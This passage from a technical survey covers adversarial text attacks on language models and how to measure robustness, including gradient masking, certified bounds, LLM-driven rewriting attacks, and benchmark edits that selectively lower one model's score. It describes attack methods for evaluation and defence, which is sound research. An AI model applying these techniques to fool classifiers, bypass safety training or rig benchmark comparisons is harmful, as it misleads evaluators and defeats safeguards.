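In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared HotFlip-style replacements with random tokens at the same positions, to test the choice of replacement separately from the choice of position. They ran the comparison on six language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, using 300 Wikipedia passages, and set the share of positions to edit at 5% or 30%.

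The attack picked positions at random. At each one, it used the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens expected to raise the model's loss most, ran the model on them, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For every accepted edit, the control put a random token from the vocabulary in the same position. Since both versions edited the same positions, the experiment tests the choice of token and provides no evidence on whether saliency identifies the right positions to edit.

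The loss here is the average negative log probability per token. The table gives its mean for each model.

| Model | Gradient, 5% | Random, 5% | Gradient, 30% | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
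| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

At 5%, the attack raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.65 more than the control did, or roughly one standard deviation across passages. For GPT-2, the difference of 0.57 means the typical probability per token was lower by a factor of about 1.8. At 30%, the differences ranged from 1.19 to 2.51.

The gradient explains only part of the attack's advantage over the random control, because the attack tried up to 50 tokens at each position and kept the best, while the control drew one. Chan and colleagues also ran the attack on GPT-2 with a shortlist of one token. At 30%, this raised the loss to 8.91, which was 0.39 above the random control, while the full shortlist raised it to 2.51 above the control. Most of the advantage therefore seems to depend on trying several candidates, although the comparison is rough because an attack with only one candidate may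 make fewer edits. A better control would test 50 random tokens at each position and keep the most damaging.

The loss may also exaggerate the harm to later predictions. If it includes the inserted tokens, as the definition suggests, the attack can raise it just by inserting tokens that are improbable in context. A second measure compared the text the model generated after the altered passage with the text it generated after the original. On a scale where 0 means identical, the difference was 0.24 to 0.26 for the attack and 0.18 for the control when 5% of the tokens could change. At 30%, the gap was small, with 0.61 to 0.64 for the attack and 0.57 to 0.58 for the control.

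None of these edits had to preserve the meaning, so the results don't show how well gradients choose among valid synonyms.

### Models that only look robust

A guided attack can fail because the model's gradients are uninformative, even if the model is easy to fool. This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identify three causes:

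- A step in the computation has no usable gradient, for example because it rounds its input or is numerically unstable.
- The model behaves randomly, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- The computation is so deep that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a major 2018 conference. Seven relied on obscuring the gradients that guide attacks. By changing how they estimated the gradients, they broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

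The same problem can affect question answering. Wang and colleagues also merged a BERT model trained on SQuAD with one of their networks that produce misleading gradients. F1 stayed at 85.2, but the share of examples in which the first word of the question had the highest gradient score rose from 0.5% to 49.0%. With Integrated Gradients, the share stayed at 5.6%. They did not attack this model with HotFlip, but a word ranking based on its gradients would wrongly start with the first word for about half of the questions.

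*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends running at least one gradient-free attack. An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. If it does, the white-box attack needs improvement, and masked gradients are a likely cause.

This warning sign is less reliable for text. Deletion ranking beat gradient ranking by 14.3 points on ordinary BERT with HowNet substitutes, although the model had no defence meant to hide its gradients. The size of the word swaps may explain the gap. A tester should therefore also measure the gap on a similar model without the defence, and suspect masking if the gap is much larger on the defended model. Inspecting the texts that only the gradient-free attack can break also helps.

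Two more of the guide's checks adapt easily to text. The first is to run a random search, which should not keep finding adversarial examples that the guided attack misses. Berger and colleagues tested a version that repeatedly samples substitutes and sometimes returns to the same word. Under the strict constraints, it fooled BERT on 17.3% of film reviews with 15.1 queries, nearly matching unknown-token ranking with half as many queries. The second check is to remove the constraints. Nearly every attack should then succeed, as happened with most of the searches in that experiment, so a low success rate suggests a fault in the attack.

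Gradient-free attacks can also fail in ways that make a model seem more robust than it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that randomised models often defeat these attacks, and that attacks relying on confidence values can fail when a defence hides or distorts those values. Extreme confidence values made TextFooler fail in this way in the temperature experiment described earlier. To avoid this problem, the paper recommends an attack that uses only the predicted label.

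*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a text attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. It replaces words with random synonyms at up to 30% of positions, stopping as soon as the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the label wrong, starting with those that make the text most similar to the original. Finally, it uses a genetic search to look for a version even closer to the original. Distorting the model's gradients or probabilities without changing its labels doesn't affect the attack.

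### Choosing an attack

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked attacks for anything longer than a few sentences. If compute isn't limited, they recommend beam search or swarm search for long texts too. The table combines this advice with the other results.

| Access | Length | Query budget | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Long | Fewer queries than words | Gradient ranking, with random order as a control |
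| Weights or probabilities | Long | A few hundred per text | Deletion or unknown-token ranking |
| Probabilities | Long, many texts | Limited | Ranking learned from earlier queries |
| Weights or probabilities | One or two sentences | Hundreds per text | Beam search |
| Weights or probabilities | Long | Tens of thousands per text | Beam search or swarm |
| Labels only | Any | Usually large | Random replacement, then restoration and genetic search |

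The tester can also reserve slow searches for the texts on which a faster attack fails. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes running a modified version of BERT-Attack, a ranked attack, on every text and then using genetic search only where the first attack failed. Genetic search could not have changed the result on the other texts, because the first attack had already succeeded on them.

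## Reporting attack results as a measure of robustness

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Researchers usually sum up an attack in one of two figures. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs for which the attack finds a wrong answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly after the attack. If a model answers C of N inputs correctly and the attack breaks K of them, then

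attack success rate = K / C

accuracy under attack = (C − K) / N.

These figures can rank two models in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 1,000 test inputs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Correct answers lost to the attack | 450 | 240 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45% | 36% |

Model B loses a smaller share of its correct answers, but model A still answers more inputs correctly after the attack. Someone choosing a model to deploy should usually look at accuracy under attack, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. The success rate isolates the attack's effect, but it is calculated on different inputs for each model. B's 600 correct answers may be mostly on easy inputs, which are probably harder to attack successfully. To compare fragility, a tester can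 calculate both success rates on only the inputs that both models got right.

Papers don't always use the terms this way. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) measures "accuracy under attack" on 1,000 inputs that the model had classified correctly, which makes it 100% minus the success rate. Its best result on Yahoo questions is 90.7%, for a convolutional network under a particle swarm attack. The network's ordinary accuracy is only 63.3%, and accuracy under attack over all inputs can't exceed that. Multiplying the two figures gives an accuracy under attack of about 57% over all inputs.

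Bouri and colleagues report this as a gain of 23.4 points over an earlier defence, which scored 67.3%. Bouri and Saoud (2025) give the same 67.3% in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, where they describe their 1,000 test inputs as a random sample and don't mention restricting it to correctly classified inputs. If the older figure does cover all inputs, converting the new defence's score to the same basis makes it about 10 points worse than the earlier one. The same conversion reverses the ranking in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and attack in the newer paper.

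*AdaptDel* (2025) uses a third term, "robust accuracy", for the share of inputs on which an attack failed or ran out of time. This measure excludes inputs the attack skipped, which in TextAttack are those the model already gets wrong. Counting time-outs as survivals can also make slow models look more robust than they are, because an attack makes fewer attempts on them before the time limit.

In question answering, the tester also has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Accuracy under attack can be replaced by the average F1 of the worst answers found. A success rate needs a cut-off, such as F1 falling below 0.5, so that dropping a harmless word from an answer doesn't count as a failure. Tests for overstability need a separate score.

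### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The quantity a tester would like to know is worst-case accuracy:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min v(x′), taken over all x′ in S(x_i),

where S(x_i) is the search space for input i, including the original text, and v is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An input counts only if the model is right on every permitted version. An attack tries some of these versions and may miss the ones that would fool the model. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as worst-case accuracy, and usually higher.

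Accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the model. Suppose a slower search finds successful attacks on 60 of the 450 inputs where an earlier search failed against model A. A's accuracy under attack then falls from 45% to 39%, although the model hasn't changed.

This also weakens comparisons between models. A's 45% and B's 36% are both upper bounds, so A's worst-case accuracy could be lower than B's if the attack worked poorly on A, for example because of gradient masking. Running several different attacks and counting an input as broken if any succeeds gives a tighter bound for each model.

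### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no permitted edit can change the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound, because an input without a proof may still be safe.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify classifiers against inserting, deleting or replacing single characters. They calculate a number G that limits how far one such edit can move the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus that of a rival. If the margin is m, the certificate covers

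k = ⌊m / G⌋ edits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With m = 2.6 and G = 1, two edits can lower the margin to 0.6 at most, so the answer is safe. Three edits might reverse it. With several rival classes, the smallest k applies.

For single edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also test every possible version of each text, which gives the exact worst-case accuracy. The table shows one of their AG News classification settings.

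| | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Exact worst-case accuracy | 62.07% | Too slow to compute |
| Certified accuracy | 38.80% | 13.93% |

With one edit, the attack missed almost no vulnerable texts, while the certified figure was 23 points too low. But only the exhaustive test could show how good the attack was, and it had to try up to 85,686 versions of a single text. With two edits, the true figure could be anywhere between 13.93% and 46.47%. The two-edit bounds were much closer, at 75.33% and 79.33%, on a sample of only 50 articles from a fake-news dataset.

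Certificates usually require special training, which can reduce accuracy a lot. On the SST-2 film reviews, ordinarily trained versions of the classifier were 86% to 89% accurate but had a certified accuracy of 0%. Versions trained for certification were only 63% to 67% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 7% to 11%. All of these classifiers have a single convolutional layer, and the certification method doesn't cover transformers.

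Attacks that substitute synonyms give only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. To find a lower bound, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, replace each number in a word's embedding with a range wide enough to cover the word's permitted synonyms, then calculate the range of every output. They certify an answer if the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of any other label. This method certified no answers for their small, ordinarily trained models. Attacks put the upper bound at about 50%, so worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

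*CluCERT* (2025) reports the certified accuracy of the large language model ChatGPT-3.5 for different numbers of changed words, and reports attack success rates separately. It uses a form of randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of an input. The resulting guarantee applies to the combined system rather than to a single run of the model, and it holds only with high probability.

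Some robustness figures described as "certified" come from attacks, not proofs. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", and Bouri and Saoud use the same term for a result of 84.3% on film reviews. Both papers prove limits on how far an edit can move a model's outputs, but these two figures come from tests against a particle swarm attack, so they can't serve as lower bounds on robust accuracy.

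Even a genuine certificate applies only to the substitutions in its search space. If that space includes only a word's eight nearest neighbours, the certificate gives no guarantee about the ninth.

### How invalid examples distort the figures

An attack's search space nearly always contains some texts whose correct answer has changed. If people reject 20% of the 450 examples that fooled model A for this reason, 360 successes remain. The success rate falls from 50% to 40%, and accuracy under attack rises from 45% to 54%.

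The correction can also change a comparison between models. Model A's corrected success rate equals the 40% reported for model B, whose examples nobody has checked. If people reject only 5% of B's 240 examples, B's success rate falls to 38%, and the original gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.

The corrected 54% is still an upper bound, because most attacks stop at the first success. When people reject that example, the tester doesn't know whether a valid edit would also have fooled the model. The tester can find out by rerunning the attack on those 90 inputs with the rejected edits forbidden. If it finds valid examples for 30 of them, accuracy under attack falls to 51%.

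Checking only a sample adds uncertainty. If people check 100 of the 450 examples and reject 20, the rejection rate for the whole set is probably between 12% and 28%. The corrected accuracy under attack is then between about 50% and 58%.

### How often published attacks broke their own rules

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on adversarial texts into four kinds. The new text may have to keep the original meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, or give readers no reason to suspect it was altered. They then check whether TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues meet the constraints they are supposed to follow.

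They asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if one contradicts the other.

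The LanguageTool grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". To test whether the changes looked suspicious, Morris and colleagues mixed original film-review sentences with TextFooler's versions and asked people which ones a computer had altered. The participants were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

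The stricter version of TextFooler described earlier had a far lower success rate on every dataset, not just the IMDB reviews. The table gives percentages for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Success, original constraints | Success, stricter constraints | Original examples with new grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 52.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 61.2 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
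| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5 | 7.2 | 26.7 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1 | 14.8 | 20.1 |

People also found the stricter attack's sentences harder to spot, identifying 58.8% correctly. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is reasonable for those attacks, but the new success rates may understate the models' weaknesses because strict filters also discard valid edits. With so few substitutes left, an attack may miss failures that a person could easily find by rewording the sentence.

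The audit also corrected an earlier comparison, in which TextFooler's higher published success rate suggested that its search method was better than the genetic attack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic search did slightly better (12.0% vs. 10.6% under the strict constraints and 95.0% vs. 91.1% under the loose ones). Changing the constraints affected the success rate far more (about 80 points) than changing the search did (less than 4 points).

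### Attacks tuned to each model, and fixed test sets

A tester comparing models can attack each one separately or give them all a fixed set of altered texts. Attacking each model separately estimates how often an attacker with access to that model could make it fail, while a fixed set measures how well the models handle the same difficult texts. Jia and Liang's AddOneSent can serve as a fixed set. Their AddSent adapts to each model and lowered F1 further.

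People need to check the examples in a fixed set only once, and every model faces the same number of invalid ones. The examples also don't depend on the tested model's gradients or probabilities, so a model can't do well simply by hiding these from the attack. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions Adversarial GLUE and AdvGLUE++ as standard datasets for testing large language models.

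The main problem is that the examples come from an attack on one of the models being compared. If a tester collects the 450 texts that fooled model A and tests models A and B on them, A scores 0% by construction. B might score 60% without being more robust, because a search aimed at B would have found different texts. Models similar to A, such as the second DistilBERT in Bayer and colleagues' experiment, are also at a disadvantage. A fairer test uses equal numbers of examples from attacks on several models, with results reported separately for each source.

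Fixed sets also become less useful with time. Once the texts are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and a model can learn to handle the known examples while new ones still fool it. A private fixed set is good for checking whether a new version of a model has got worse, but the tester has to run the attack again on the defended model to find out whether a defence works.

Attacks tuned to each model also have a drawback, because the same program can attack one model strongly and another weakly. Equal query limits help but don't guarantee equal strength. When the two designs give different results, the tester should look for a reason, such as extreme confidence values that disable the tuned attack.

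### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How the tester chose them, how many, and accuracy before the attack | Readers can convert one rate into the other and judge whether the result applies to other inputs |
| Search space | Source of substitutes, permitted edits, every threshold and the limit on edits | Looser constraints can raise the success rate far more than a better search does |
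| Query budget | Results at several limits, with failures that hit the limit listed separately | A low success rate may only mean that the attack stopped early |
| Scoring method | Method, baseline, probability or logit, and whether the attack recomputes the scores | Unfaithful scores can send the attack to the wrong words |
| Random-order control | Success and queries with the same edits in random order | Without it, nobody can tell whether the saliency scores helped |
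| Gradient-free check | Results of at least one search that uses only the model's outputs | Masked gradients can make a fragile model look robust |
| Human validation | Exact question, number of judges and share of examples rejected | Invalid examples inflate the success rate |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs and the spread of results, for both the attack and the training | One run may be unusually lucky or unlucky |

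How the attacked inputs were chosen matters because some methods deliberately pick fragile ones. Cheng and colleagues score each input by how much the model distorts its distances to similar inputs, and report that attacking the most fragile inputs first makes attacks more successful. This is a good way to find faults quickly, but the resulting success rate can't be generalized to the whole test set the way one from a random sample could.

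The gradient-free check is most informative if it also uses no saliency scores. In a student project, *Salience-Based Adversarial Attacks for Empirical Evaluation of NLP Classification Robustness*, Newell compared a saliency-guided attack based on masking with genetic search and random word choice on three classifiers. The saliency-guided attack moved the models' scores furthest when the attacks replaced words with synonyms, but genetic search did better on average for all three classifiers when the replacements were similarly spelled words. On an emotion classifier, for example, genetic search moved the scores by an average of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.172 for the saliency-guided attack and 0.096 for random choice. Newell suggests that a one-letter change can turn an unimportant word into an important one, which a ranking of the original words can't reflect.

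In human validation, the tester should ask whether the correct answer is still the same, since it can change even when the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label. The share of rejected examples is more useful than an average rating, since the average can be just above 4 even when many examples fail.

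An accuracy under attack of 45%, measured on 1,000 random inputs, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If two models are tested on separate samples of this size, a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same inputs usually reduces this noise.

Differences between training runs can be much larger. In one of Xie and Alanwar's experiments, a method of training for certification changed the ordinary accuracy of Mamba, a network that reads text in sequence, by an average of −9.9 points over three runs. The 95% interval ran from −28.6 to +8.8, so three runs were too few to establish whether the method lowered accuracy. Someone comparing training methods therefore needs to train several copies of each model, because repeating the attack on a single copy can't reveal this variation.

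## Applying the method to models that generate text

The classifiers and extractive systems in the earlier experiments choose from a limited set of outputs. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. As *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out, each step is still a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. Any of the usual scoring methods can therefore explain a single step. The log probability of an answer y_1 … y_T to a prompt x is the sum over all the steps:

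log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

An attacker who wants one ranking of the prompt's words has to decide which of these steps to explain.

### Which tokens to explain

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that saliency scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the question they are used to answer. This requires choosing the quantity to explain, what to hold fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which inputs may receive a score.

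Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and an attacker wants to know which tokens most influenced "noir". If the saliency method scores all earlier tokens, "Le chien est" scores high because it helps predict the next word. If the method scores only the prompt, "black" scores highest. The attacker can edit the prompt but not the model's own words, so only the ranking of prompt tokens is useful.

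Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 short factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%, and tokens that mark the format of the conversation 36%. Three quarters of the attribution was therefore on tokens that an attack on the question can't change. Nguyen warns against concluding from scores like these that the prompt hardly mattered.

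Integrated Gradients changes all the scored tokens together, so including the model's own tokens also affects the scores of the prompt. Deleting the unwanted scores from the list afterwards doesn't undo this. When Nguyen held the model's tokens at their real values throughout, nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. Switching between the logit, the probability and the log probability of the same output token changed the top five about as much. An attack limited to five edits would start with quite different words depending on these settings.

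Holding the model's own text fixed can hide indirect effects. If a model copies a number from the prompt into its working and then takes its final answer from the working, the number in the prompt may get little credit for the answer, even though changing it would change the working too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces influence through the generated tokens to capture these effects. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores each prompt token by how much including it raises the probability of the whole response. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that the usual linear approximations miss much of how such models generate text, and add second-order effects to the score.

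Scoring the whole response has a drawback as well, because it mixes the content of an answer with its wording. Suppose a model answers the question about the museum with "The museum opened its doors in 1911", and deleting a word from the question lowers the log probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Deleted word | Fall for "The museum opened its doors in" | Fall for "1911" | Total |
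|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| open | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The total score for the whole answer ranks "year" first, but deleting that word mostly affects the phrasing. An attacker who wants a wrong date should score only "1911" and start by changing "open". When an answer depends on a long chain of intermediate steps, the score has to include those steps.

Nguyen advises comparing deletions by recalculating the probability of the original answer after each one, rather than generating a new answer. Checking whether an attack has succeeded does require a new answer, because a lower probability for the original may only mean that the model now words the same answer differently.

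### Integrated Gradients in mixture-of-experts models

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router switches experts and the output jumps. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the attribution scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

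On 60 questions, the median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps, the usual remedy, didn't reliably shrink it. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had selected for the real input, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Freezing the router has a drawback for an attacker, though, because the router can select different experts once the attacker edits a word.

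A ranking can still be useful when its scores fail the completeness check. For 91% of the output tokens tested, deleting tokens in the order of their scores did more damage than deleting them in random order, and the size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. For these models, a comparison with random order is a better test of the scores than completeness. Deletion scores avoid the completeness problem because they don't use a path.

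### Deciding whether a free-text answer is wrong

Chan and colleagues measured loss in their experiment with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, so they didn't have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. But a tester who wants a success rate does. The simplest solution is to restrict the output to a letter, a digit or a final number that software can extract. The tester should count answers in the wrong format separately, because an edit that makes a model reply with a sentence instead of a letter may not have changed which option it would pick.

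A human or another language model usually has to judge long answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested how well three models predict which of two long answers people prefer. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a simple statistical model that used nine measures of answer quality. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout by about two percentage points but hardly affected GPT-4o. In 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer.

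People also disagree about which answer is better, so these figures don't show how often a judge would miss a wrong date. But they suggest that an edit could change the verdict merely by making the answer longer. Giving the judge a reference answer and having people check a sample of its verdicts reduces that risk.

Randomness can produce false successes too. Suppose a model answers an unedited question wrongly in one run out of ten. If an attack tries 50 edits that don't change this error rate and stops at the first wrong answer, it will appear to succeed 99.5% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, so the tester should run both the original and the edited question several times before counting a success.

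### Scores from a closed model's outputs

If the model's weights are available, the tester can use gradients as before. *Adversarial Lens* (2025) also takes replacement words from the predictions at a model's intermediate layers. Researchers have also used gradient-guided search to attack the safety training of generative models.

Closed models require other methods. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, computed SHAP scores for GPT-4o-mini through its interface. Their prompt listed the categories and asked for a single digit, and the interface returned log probabilities with the answer. They altered only the text to classify and recorded how the probability of each digit changed.

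To push a text from class A to class B, they ranked words by

ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w),

where S_A and S_B are a word's scores for the two classes. In one news item, "state" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040. Replacing it with "commonwealth" changed the label from world news to business.

Gniewkowski and colleagues averaged the SHAP scores over a separate set of texts and used the same ranking for every attack, so they had to compute the scores for only 100 news items and 40 Polish Wikipedia articles. The table gives the success rates on the test texts as percentages.

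| Texts | Edit | BERT | OpenChat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | Synonyms | 2.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| English news | Deleted letters | 3.0 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Polish Wikipedia | Synonyms | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Polish Wikipedia | Deleted letters | 10.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The two chat models were only 85% accurate on the news items, compared with 99% on the Polish articles, so the news items probably included more borderline cases that an attack could flip. Targeting a particular class made little difference. With synonym substitutions, 3.0% of GPT-4o-mini's news items moved to the chosen class under the targeted ranking, compared with 2.5% under the ordinary ranking. Gniewkowski and colleagues state that guided attacks succeed about as often as brute force with far fewer queries, but they report no results for brute force or random word choice. The experiment therefore shows that saliency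 scores can be obtained from a closed model, but not how much they help.

If an interface returns no probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but this takes many queries. Suppose deleting a word lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 60%. With 20 answers to each version, the standard error of the difference is 14 points, so the effect could easily go unnoticed. With 100 answers it is about 6 points, but scoring every word in a 15-word question then takes 1,600 queries, including 100 for the original question.

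In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use only the text of a chatbot's prompts and responses to train a separate model to recognise which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. Once trained, this model needs no further queries to the chatbot. It identifies sentences rather than words, and the associations it learns may not be causal, so an attacker would still have to test individual edits. Rezaee and colleagues reject the easier option of asking the chatbot to explain itself, because the explanation comes from the same process they want to check and may be plausible but false.

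### Transfer from an open model

Researchers can also find the edits on an open model and then try them on the closed one. Jahan and colleagues did this with models that judge long answers. They trained ModernBERT, an open model that accepts long texts, to predict which of two answers people prefer, then attacked it on 1,416 test pairs. TextFooler's synonyms changed its choice for 15.6% of the pairs, and DeepWordBug's misspellings changed it for 25%.

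They then gave the altered answers to GPT-4o. Its accuracy fell from 69.4% to about 67.6% with TextFooler and about 62.0% with DeepWordBug, relative drops of 2.64% and 10.67%. Guessing would score around 50%, so DeepWordBug's misspellings removed more than a third of GPT-4o's advantage over chance.

However, the misspellings may also have changed which answer is better. A reader who slightly preferred one answer might well prefer the other once the first contains typing errors. Jahan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with people's preferences for the original answers, so a reasonable response to worse spelling would count as an error. This objection applies less to the TextFooler result, but that effect is small.

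### A second language model that proposes edits

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, replace both the saliency scores and the synonym list with a language model. Their attack needs only the target's labels:

1. One model suggests why the target classified the text as it did.
2. Another turns that explanation into instructions for changing the text.
3. A third rewrites the text accordingly.
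4. A fourth checks that the new version is similar enough to the original.
5. If the target's label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds of feedback in all.

The same language model can fill all four roles. A simpler version of the attack skips the first two steps, and the rewriting model selects what to change. The table gives success rates in per cent.

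| Task | GPT-4o attacking itself | Same, without explanations | GPT-4o attacking Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5 | 25.3 | 53.1 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 92.0 | 93.1 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Fake news | 65.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Spam, second dataset | 47.4 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

When GPT-4o attacked itself, the explanations helped a lot on only one of the five tasks. They raised the cost from $0.015 to $0.070 per text. When Llama-3-70B attacked itself, the version without explanations did better on both spam datasets, but many of its rewritten messages were short fragments of the originals, which the similarity check should have rejected.

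These success rates are far higher than those for synonym attacks on chat models, probably because many of the rewrites changed the text's correct category. Sultana and colleagues found that rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive, that spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that fake news sometimes gained a fictional setting. A message without a link or number may no longer be spam. The researchers don't report how many rewrites people would still put in the original category.

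When Sultana and colleagues gave the edited texts to other classifiers, the texts fooled them 68% to 100% of the time. The classifiers may share a weakness, but the same result would be expected if the texts had become harmless. Before relying on this method, a tester should have people label the edited texts without seeing the originals.

### Benchmark questions that hurt one chosen model

Edits that lower one model's performance more than others' can distort a comparison between them. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general and academic knowledge. They allowed edits to the question and the instructions but not to the answer options, and guided the search for edits with the probabilities the target model assigned to the letters A to D.

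They ran the BAE attack, which uses BERT to suggest words, in its usual form and in a stricter form that counted an edit only if the target model answered wrongly and two other models answered correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent when Mistral-7B was the target.

| Model | Original questions | Usual attack | With the further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (target) | 59 | 47 | 46 |
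| Qwen2-7B | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 64 | 71 |

The other two models did so well largely because the condition rejected edits that hurt them. The experiment therefore shows that somebody who controls the wording of a benchmark can lower one model's score by 13 points without lowering the others', but it doesn't show that Mistral is unusually fragile. Even the usual attack changed the models' ranking when Qwen2-7B was the target. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 74% to 52%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 69% to 60%.

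Some of the edits changed "Answer:" to "note" in the instructions. Dubrovsky and colleagues counted any reply without a valid letter as wrong, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from how the replies were formatted.

Another method doesn't need the target model's probabilities. A language model paraphrased the questions and was trained on the paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-7B fail while the other models kept their answers. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy had fallen from 81% to 71%.

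### Typing errors and filler words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models with random edits. They altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school mathematics.

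| Model | Original | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

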